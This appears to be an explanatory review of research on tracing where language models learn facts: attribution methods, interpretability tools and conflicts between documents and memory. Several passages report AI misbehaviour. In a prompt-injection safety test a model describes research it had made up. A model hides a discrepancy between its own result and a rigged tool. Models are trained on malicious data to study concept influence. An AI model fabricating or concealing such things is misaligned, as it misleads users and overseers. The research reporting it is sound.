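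Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on English Wikipedia and examined 3,221 facts. Each fact linked two names that occurred together at least ten times, such as Warsaw and the country it is the capital of. The model had learned 20.5% of these facts, or about 660. The team then removed every sentence that mentioned both names, along with sentences that mentioned only one of them if that name was not too common, and trained a second model. The second model lost only 261 of the facts the first had learned.

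For the other 400 or so, the second model still ranked the right answer first. The filter may have missed some sentences that used other spellings, and the model may have inferred some answers from general patterns or related facts. Either way, a model can give a correct answer without the documents that most obviously support it.

The team then applied three attribution methods to the facts that did depend on the removed sentences. At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names, or 35% for a model trained on a different corpus. With K-FAC, which is closely related to EK-FAC, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia test mentioned only one of the names, for example Paris without France.

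Some of these sentences may have influenced the model, since it could learn from them how common an answer is. Others look like errors. About 22% were fragments such as a place and a date, and Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high rank to a step in the calculation that favours very short texts. If the same pattern held for the bridge, a list of the most influential pages would include many that mention the town but few that give the year.

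The methods did much better with grammar. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the same construction. But the models in this study were tiny by current standards. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Ruis and colleagues for models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

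### Newer ways to estimate influence

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the Hessian in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They create many slightly different versions of a trained model by repeatedly changing its parameters at random, with a penalty that keeps them near their original values. For each version, they record the error on a training document and on the answer. If the two errors rise and fall together, the document and the answer depend on the same parameters, and the document gets a high influence score.

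In retraining experiments with small image models, this method predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, but it did worse on a language model with 14 million parameters. It was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models in the speed test. The team did not test its accuracy on those models because retraining them was too expensive, and nobody else has done so yet.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, look for the training documents that strengthened a concept, such as malice, rather than those that made one response more likely. The concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on sets in which half the examples were bad, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice. They then ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again. The retrained models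 were clearly less malicious, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions for choosing which examples to remove.

An approximation that measures only how strongly each text activates the concept took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. The team used it to select the safest 5% of a real collection of assistant conversations. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole collection, and scored lower for malice (0.8 versus 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100).

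This evidence is strong because it comes from actual retraining, and it can help a developer find where a bad habit came from. It is less useful for the bridge example, because a date in one answer may depend on only a few pages. The effect of removing data is easy to see for a tendency such as malice because it appears in many responses.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from the answer and make two copies of the finished model. They train one copy to produce the answer more readily and the other less readily, then measure the error of both on every training text. The texts whose errors differ most between the two copies receive the highest scores. The method relies on the hypothesis that influence is symmetric, meaning that if training on the answer changes how well the model predicts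 a document, then training on the document probably affected the answer.

To test a ranking of training texts by their influence on a response, researchers took the ten highest-scoring texts, trained the original model on them for one more step and measured how much the probability of the response changed. For a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, it changed by 77.7% on average, compared with 57.0% for texts chosen by word matching and 8.8% for random texts. When they used only the top text, word matching did better. They also retrained a second model, trained on literary texts, without the highest-scoring passages for four responses. The error on those responses rose more than when they removed passages chosen by other methods.

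Berdoz and colleagues used models trained on at most 230 million tokens. Their method needs two passes through the entire corpus for each response, which they call impractical for commercial models. It also scores each text separately, and they acknowledge that this misses the joint effects of groups of texts, so the ten pages about the bridge would remain a problem.

These tests give conflicting results about which methods are good. TrackStar, which uses compressed gradients, was the best of the three methods that Sindlinger and colleagues tried on facts. In the Wikipedia test by Berdoz and colleagues, the ten texts it selected scored 8.9%, hardly better than random ones. The two teams used different versions of TrackStar and different measures of success, so both results may be right. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates only weakly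 matched the effects of changing the data.

Such disagreement matters if money or blame depends on the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could, in bad faith, pick whichever method supports their claim about data influence. A newspaper and a developer could present conflicting rankings, each from a published method, and nobody could afford the retraining needed to show which was closer to the truth.

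### Searching for identical wording

Searching for matching text takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with the complete training data of the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo 2 models, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

The tool is fast because its developers sorted the corpus in advance. They took the text starting at each position in the corpus and put all these texts in order, like the entries in a dictionary, so the tool can look up any phrase almost at once. For each position in the answer, it finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs word for word in the corpus. It keeps the rarest passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by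 how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool displayed training documents that contain these words, usually with a link to the original web page, so a reader can judge whether the page is reliable.

However, finding the same words in a document does not show that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues say that users should not treat the documents as causes or citations. If the chatbot writes that the bridge "opened to traffic in 1932", the tool may well find this phrase in articles about other bridges. It may also miss all ten pages that give the right date in different words. GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the top document for each answer scored 1.82 on average.

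Small changes in wording can defeat the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share, and for longer pieces of code the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace's display can also mislead because it merges overlapping matches into one highlight. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that a highlighted passage may therefore never occur as a whole in the corpus.

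Unlike influence estimates, text matching can establish that a particular passage was in the training data. If an answer repeats a long and unusual passage, coincidence is very unlikely, which is why memorised text is important in copyright cases. A date is far too short to provide this kind of evidence.

### Models built to be traceable

Developers could also prepare for tracing during training. Liu and colleagues mention one such approach, source-aware training, in which Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained language models to cite documents from their own pretraining data. A reader would then get a source with the answer, with no later search or calculation.

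The model learns to produce such citations, too. It could name a plausible source just as it can produce a plausible year, so someone would still have to test whether the answer depends on the document. With the ten pages, the model might correctly cite the encyclopaedia but would have given the same date without it.

A more drastic approach is to keep facts out of the parameters, so that the model has to answer from documents in its context, which an engineer can remove in seconds. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Nadkarni and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues, in which removing or anonymising names in the training text suppressed the learning of facts. Cohen and colleagues call the result "knowledgeless language models". Such a model can answer fewer questions when it has no document to work from. Keeping facts out is also difficult. Sindlinger and colleagues' own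 model kept some 400 of its 660 facts after they had removed the sentences that stated them.

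## What can researchers see inside a model as it produces an answer?

Even when nobody can trace "1932" to a training document, developers can examine the calculation that produced it. They can record the activations, change some of them and run the calculation again. They need a way to tell which activations represent something recognisable, such as the bridge, the town or the year.

A language model processes text through a series of stages called layers, often several dozen. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

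### Finding concepts in the activations

Researchers look for features because single neurons, the units inside the MLP blocks, often respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, link this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

A model can store more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. Suppose it has two numbers and three concepts. It can give each concept a direction on a flat sheet, at 120 degrees to the other two. When one concept is present, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, which the model can treat as zero. When two are present, they interfere, and each of their readings falls to 0.5. The scheme therefore works well as long as few concepts are present at a time. With thousands of numbers,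 a model can fit far more directions than numbers, provided the directions may overlap slightly.

To recover these directions, researchers train a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a list of activations h as a weighted sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where each d is the direction of one feature and each a is its strength. Training rewards a close match to h but penalises using many features, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. The result measures which features are present and how strongly. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

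A feature can be present without affecting the answer. The same is true of anything researchers find with a probe, a simple classifier that reads one chosen property, such as how credible a document seems, from the activations. To find out what affects the answer, researchers remove, strengthen or replace a feature and measure how the output probabilities change.

### How a model recalls a fact

Early research focused on where a model stores facts. Meng and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, in which they corrupted the input and then restored particular activations to see which ones brought back the original answer. Their results pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers.

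*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how a stored fact reaches the answer in two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The researchers gave each model about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They then blocked attention between chosen tokens in a few neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

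A model begins recalling facts about a subject at the last token of the subject's name, where MLP blocks in the early layers add related information. Geva and colleagues converted the activations at that token directly into words. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-ranked words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten early MLP blocks in a row cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

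Next, information about the relation, in this case ownership, moves to the end of the sentence. Blocking attention to the words expressing the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. In later layers, attention at the end of the sentence extracts the attribute needed for the answer from the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject in these layers lowered that probability by up to 60%.

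In this last step, GPT-2's attention picks the eventual answer out from many other candidates. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the activations at the subject's name, but an attention block then ranked it first for 68.2% of the sentences.

If recall works this way for the bridge, early layers add the town, the river and perhaps the year to the model's representation of the bridge's name, and attention in later layers extracts the year because the question asks when the bridge opened. The model does not look up a text at any of these steps.

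The account is incomplete even for GPT-2, because attention did not extract the answer in nearly a third of the sentences. Finding where a model stores a fact was also less useful than researchers had hoped. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hase and colleagues, who could change a fact by editing parameters outside the places where earlier methods had located it.

### Attribution graphs and two-step answers

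Many questions require a model to combine facts. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The right answer is Austin, but the sentence never mentions Texas, the state that links the two cities.

The team first built a replacement model, in which 30 million features approximate the original model's MLP blocks. For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature strengthened or weakened other features, and how much it influenced the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and these influences as arrows. A complete graph is too large to read, so the team removed weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

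In the graph for Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for "capital", activate features that make the word "Austin" more likely. The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use both paths at once.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model used the intermediate step.

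Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Where the replacement model does not match the original, the graph contains "error nodes", which influence the answer but have no interpretation.

The graphs also leave out how the model directs its attention. They hold the original model's attention patterns fixed, so they show what information came from an earlier token but not why the model attended to that token. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, such a graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options without explaining how the model identified 1945 as correct. This is a serious gap for questions about sources. If the chatbot has both the newspaper and the encyclopaedia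 in its context, the graph might show that "1932" came from the encyclopaedia, but the choice between the two pages may lie in attention patterns that the graph does not explain.

Lindsey and colleagues also found part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers from its parameters. Features associated with being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model declined to answer. When the team strengthened the features for known answers, the model named a seemingly random sport.

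The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated the features for familiar names, which weakened the features that lead to a refusal. A bridge's familiar name could similarly lead the model to give a year it never learned.

### The Jacobian lens

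Building a replacement model with millions of features takes a lot of computation. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues presented a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For any token and layer, the lens ranks the words that the activations there make the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

The method rests on a table called a Jacobian. Suppose someone slightly changes one number in the list at layer ℓ. The later layers pass the change on, and the numbers in the final layer change as well. The Jacobian records how much each final number changes for each number in layer ℓ. On a single prompt, it mixes the general effect of an activation with the particular use the model makes of it there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it:

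J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The average covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. It gives one table per layer, which researchers calculate once and can then apply to any new text with the formula

readout = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ, t)))

J(ℓ) stands in for all the layers after ℓ. The rest is the model's usual last step, in which norm rescales the list to a standard size, W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and so treats every layer as if it used the same coding as the last one.

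*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two lenses on a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the word "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher.

### Swapping one concept for another

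A word in the readout could be a by-product that plays no part in the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues tested what happens when they change it. Each word has its own direction in the activations. To swap two words, the researchers measure how much of each direction the activations contain, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else alone:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the two directions, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. For example, if an activation contains 6 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", the swap removes 5 units of "spider" and adds 5 units of "ant".

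Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model normally answers 8, and "spider" appears in the readout of its internal activity, though not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" and "ant" inside the model, it answered 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, these swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

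Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, to check whether the direction for "ant" simply contains some of the answer "6". Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This would be expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

Another experiment tested whether different calculations draw on the same representation. The team made the same swap, replacing "France" with "China", in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the currency also changed to the yuan.

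The swap often failed in a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words. It produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and it failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. These results are a reason for caution about dates, since a model may represent numbers in a way that the J-lens does not capture, or calculate with them elsewhere.

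### What the model can do without the J-space

Each layer has as many of these directions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, but only a few are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that such small combinations can form. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. *J-Space* points out that this percentage doesn't measure how much of the model's information the J-space contains.

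The J-space, a small part of a model's activity, strongly affects what the model can report. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of an item from a category and then name it. They split the representation of each item into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then swapped each part separately at equal strength. Swapping the part inside brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside.

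The team then suppressed the J-space in Sonnet 4.5 by removing the ten most active directions at each token across a range of layers. To target the model's internal reasoning, they left in place directions for words it was about to write. With the widest range of layers, performance on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero. Scores for classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage barely changed. Scores on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working, probably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

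The results for factual recall are mixed. Anthropic says that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space, and the multiple-choice results support this. But on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions where the model has to produce the answer itself, Sonnet 4.5's score fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Recognising the right answer in a list may need less of the J-space than recalling it without help.

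Finding the bridge's opening date on a retrieved page is similar to the passage test, which the model passed without its most active J-space contents. Much of a model's use of sources may therefore happen outside the part of its activity that it can report on. If so, asking the chatbot why it used the encyclopaedia would not reveal the process. This is an inference, because the test shows that the model can extract an answer without the J-space, not that it normally does. The test also did not involve a choice between pages that disagree.

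A related experiment shows that a word can appear in a readout without affecting the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. So if "encyclopaedia" appeared in a readout while the chatbot was writing "1932", that would not show that the encyclopaedia had influenced the date.

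In at least one case, the J-lens revealed a judgement about sources that was missing from the model's answer. During a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research on AI models, and an auditing program returned invented reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored these reports in its answer and described research progress that it had made up. As the model processed the search results, the readout contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model recognised the results as an attempt to manipulate it and therefore left them out. The readout makes this plausible, but rerunning the test with those concepts removed would provide stronger evidence.

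### What the lens misses

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can display "prompt" and "injection" but not the combined idea of a prompt injection. A year split into two tokens would cause the same problem. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the researchers cannot make sense of some readouts in the middle layers. They also do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

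The readout is also an unordered collection of words, a limit that may matter more for studying sources. Gurnee and colleagues note that "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear in it without any sign of how they are related. In the bridge example, a readout with "newspaper", "encyclopaedia", "1931" and "1932" would not show which year the model had linked to which source.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original weights every token equally when averaging the Jacobians, including tokens that add a lot of noise. The new version sorts the activations at each layer into groups, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and combines these Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad groups. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it detected intermediate steps more reliably than the original,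 but they ask readers to treat this result as preliminary. Its output is still a list of single tokens, so it does not solve the problem of linking years to sources.

### Describing activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders can describe an activation in more than single words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build them from two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to minimize the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. In three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

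The method assumes that a description good enough to rebuild an activation must contain much of what the activation represents. Researchers cannot check this directly because, as Anthropic notes, nobody knows what the activation encodes. Some statements in the descriptions are clearly false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a specific chronicle that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that statements which recurred at several tokens were more often true. Because the details are less reliable, the tool is poorly suited to showing which page each of two years came from.

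Descriptions of a model's internal activity can still suggest what to test. In one case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later relied on its own answer.

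The researchers then checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote the answer, it attended to both its own earlier result and the tool's output, but more strongly to the earlier result. Two different methods support this account, which explains much about one conflict between a model's own calculation and an outside source. It does not explain why the model attended more to its earlier result, or whether the same would happen if the conflict were about the date of a bridge.

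### Can these tools show where a model learned a fact?

An engineer could use such methods to test whether "1932" came from a page in the context or from the parameters. If the date came from the parameters, someone would still have to find out which training texts put it there.

In some cases, no inspection of the model could reveal which publication supplied a sentence. Suppose the newspaper and the encyclopaedia printed the same sentence about the bridge, and the training corpus contained the sentence but not the name of the publication. Training uses only the tokens, so if the developer replaced one copy with the other and changed nothing else, the resulting model would be identical.

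Training texts often contain signs of their origin, such as a publication's name, a web address or a characteristic style. A model can learn to associate a fact with these signs, just as it learns to associate Dallas with Texas. Source-aware training creates such associations on purpose.

However, an active feature for a source does not show that the model learned a fact from that source. Suppose researchers found that a feature for Wikipedia was active whenever the model wrote "1932". The model might have learned the date from Wikipedia or from a local history website that mentions Wikipedia, or it might associate Wikipedia with the history of bridges in general. A plausible association can produce a false attribution, as in the mistake about Karpathy, where the model linked a well-known researcher to a well-known paper in his field.

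Researchers could use invented facts to test whether a model encodes where its facts came from. They could assign each fact at random to one of two fictional publications, train a model on both, and then ask about the facts without naming either publication. If they could tell from the model's activations as it answered which publication each fact came from, the model would have kept some record of the fact's origin. They could then alter those activations to see whether the record affected the answers. A positive result would still not prove that a commercial model keeps such records for facts it learned from ordinary web pages.

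Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced one odd behaviour back to training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English with the answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

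The descriptions told the researchers what to look for, and they found the examples by searching the training data. Someone without access to that data could not have confirmed the suspicion. The examples also followed a distinctive pattern that the researchers could search for, an English question with a foreign-language answer. A search for the bridge's name and "1932" would return all ten pages that give the date, with no such pattern to tell them apart.

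## How does a model decide what to believe when its sources disagree?

Suppose a search has put the newspaper's page into the chatbot's context. The page gives 1931, but the model would be more likely to answer 1932 from its parameters alone. This is a knowledge conflict, in which documents contradict each other or the model's parametric knowledge. Saying that the model "believes" the newspaper here means only that "1931" becomes the likelier answer. Such conflicts are common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Liu, Roth and others in which 25% of general questions brought up contradictory documents, even when the question was unambiguous.

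### A document against the model's memory

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by editing documents. They took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked whom the country fought in the First World War. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage, and calculated

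memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

A model that gives the original answer 20 times, the substituted one 50 times and something else 30 times has a ratio of 20/70, or 0.29. One model gave the original answer despite the edited passage up to 20% of the time, and another, trained on questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. The ratio rose with size across four versions of the model, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

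Swapping single words can leave a passage inconsistent, however. One that moves the American capital to London may still mention the Washington Monument. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting each wrong answer. They tested eight models, each only on questions where its answer from memory was stable. A model that saw only the fluent passage usually followed it, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a figure of 96% of cases. When the model also saw a passage that agreed with its memory, it tended to keep its original answer.

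So the same model can accept or reject a document's claim that contradicts what it learned in training, depending on what else is in the context. With only the newspaper's page, the chatbot would probably answer "1931". If the search also returned the encyclopaedia's page, "1932" would have support from both a document and the parameters.

In later tests for *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a single document at least 94% of the time, even on facts they had learned well. But *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), the most thorough check of these patterns, gives reason to doubt any general figure. The researchers repeated on 31 models a 2023 experiment by Yu and colleagues. They told each model a false capital for a country and then asked it for the capital, and they also tested facts about athletes, books, companies and languages.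 Larger models did give memorised answers more often, and a coherent passage made every model more likely to adopt the false answer, but other results depended heavily on details that should not matter.

The 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 gave memorised answers at rates that differed by 95 percentage points between a question-and-answer format and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". In Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, inserting 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. Similar filler lowered that share by as much as 39 points in some models from Alibaba and the French company Mistral.

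Post-training had no consistent effect either. It reduced memorised answers by an average of 13 points in Qwen3 and raised them by 21 points in one version of Mistral's Ministral 3. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. A developer who reports that a model relies more on documents than on its memory would have to specify which questions were tested and how they were worded.

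They also point out that a model may follow a document simply because it has not memorised a competing answer. When the context contained a false statement about a book's author, the smaller models almost never gave the correct name, but they could not give it without the false statement either. If a document gives "1931" for an obscure bridge, a model might repeat it without having memorised any other date.

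### Attention heads that pull in opposite directions

Some researchers have looked for the components that settle such conflicts. Each attention block consists of several attention heads, which work separately. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 1,200 heads. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* that some heads in the model's later layers bring in the memorised answer and others copy the answer from the document. They called these memory heads and context heads. Switching off context heads raised the average share of memorised answers in eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off memory heads raised the share of answers that followed the document from 50.3% to 88.8%.

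Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one correct and one false. It chose the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time, although the correct statement came first in their template, which may have helped. When they blocked attention to different parts of the input, they found that the model now copied the answer from the statement that agreed with its stored knowledge of the country, instead of drawing it from that knowledge directly.

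If the chatbot works in the same way, its parameters would determine which page it copied from, and it would copy "1932" from the encyclopaedia's page. A citation to the encyclopaedia would then correctly show where the date came from, but it would not explain why the model used that date rather than the newspaper's.

The division into memory heads and context heads proved unreliable. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared conflicts created by one false sentence with conflicts created by a coherent false passage. In a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, two of the four most influential heads had opposite effects in the two cases. Switching off one of them raised the probability of the document's answer by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. Four heads are a small sample, but they are the ones an engineer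 would have relied on.

The effects of adjusting several attention heads also do not simply add up. For coherent passages, the model gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Adjusting the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and adjusting the top three raised it to 0.24, but adjusting the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong suggest that changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which then behave differently. They therefore run the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few reliable heads with no adjustments, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. This steered six models towards either the memorised answer or the one in the passage better than earlier methods did, but it does not explain how a model chooses between them without intervention.

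Conflicts can also arise inside the parameters, for example if the training corpus contained both years. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) locates such conflicts in the last few layers of four models. It tentatively proposes that separate circuits retrieve different pieces of knowledge and the strongest signal determines the output. If so, no component compares how well the two years are supported.

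### A single direction that shifts reliance on documents

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a simpler mechanism than a collection of attention heads in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely on it alone. They trained the model further until it followed both instructions reliably, then compared its activations in the two cases.

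By copying activations from one case to the other, they found that layers 12 to 16 determine which source the model will use. The answer itself appears later, with layer 24 playing an important part. They then searched the activations at layer 16 for a single direction that carries the choice. To set it by hand, they replaced the amount of that direction in the activations h:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

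Here u is the direction, with length 1, and u · h is the amount of it already present. The new amount, c, was 6 to steer towards the document and −6 to steer towards memory. For example, if the activations contained 2 units of u, steering towards memory would replace those 2 units with −6 and leave the rest of the activations unchanged.

Minder and colleagues removed the written instruction and used only this adjustment. They counted a case as a success only if the model gave the document's answer at one setting and the memorised answer at the other. The model succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction worked in 73% of cases on the ordinary assistant version of Llama, which had never been trained on the task. The researchers found similar directions in models from Google and Mistral.

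This is one of the clearest known mechanisms for how models use sources. Small changes in a prompt might move the model along this direction, which would help explain why wording can have such large effects, but nobody has tested that link. The experiments show that changing the model's position along the direction changes its answer, but not what sets that position when a user asks a question without saying which source to trust. Steering also worked better when the model could copy the answer from the document than when it had to use the document as one step in a calculation. Because the direction only separates documents from memory, it cannot determine whether the model believes the newspaper or the encyclopaedia.

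### Does it matter who made the statement?

To study disagreements between documents, researchers have to keep the model's memory from interfering. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this by inventing people, buildings, organisations and events. They created 7,440 pairs of descriptions that differ in one detail, such as a date of birth, with both versions equally plausible. They also invented the sources, so that a model could not draw on what it had learned about a real newspaper. Both descriptions appeared as tables, which removed differences in writing style.

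Each of 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, first chose between the two versions without any sources. It then chose again with a source attached to each. The measure of source preference for version A is

SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source, and 0.70 when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. The model's preference for the agency over the user is then 0.15. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for the value itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option is in a particular position.

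Across the models, government agencies ranked above newspapers, which ranked above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Every model gave more weight to a statement with a source than to one marked as having none, and more weight to newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

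Schuster and colleagues then asked each of the 13 models which of two sources was more credible, in 15 comparisons per model, or 195 in total. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, or about one in five, the stated preference was the opposite of the behaviour. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, named older people as more credible than younger ones but had favoured the younger ones in the conflict test. Developers therefore have to measure a model's source preferences from its behaviour, because asking the model can give the wrong answer.

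The models also had too little information to know which version was true, yet most of them rarely abstained when given the option. When the test included an answer saying that the question had no answer, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave it a probability of 0.2%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%, but this fell to 46% once the tables had sources. The ranking of sources stayed the same in 11 of the 13 models, so the forced choice alone doesn't explain it.

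### Repetition can outweigh the source

A statement's position in this hierarchy turned out to be fragile. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against the same competing information from social media, presented in three ways:

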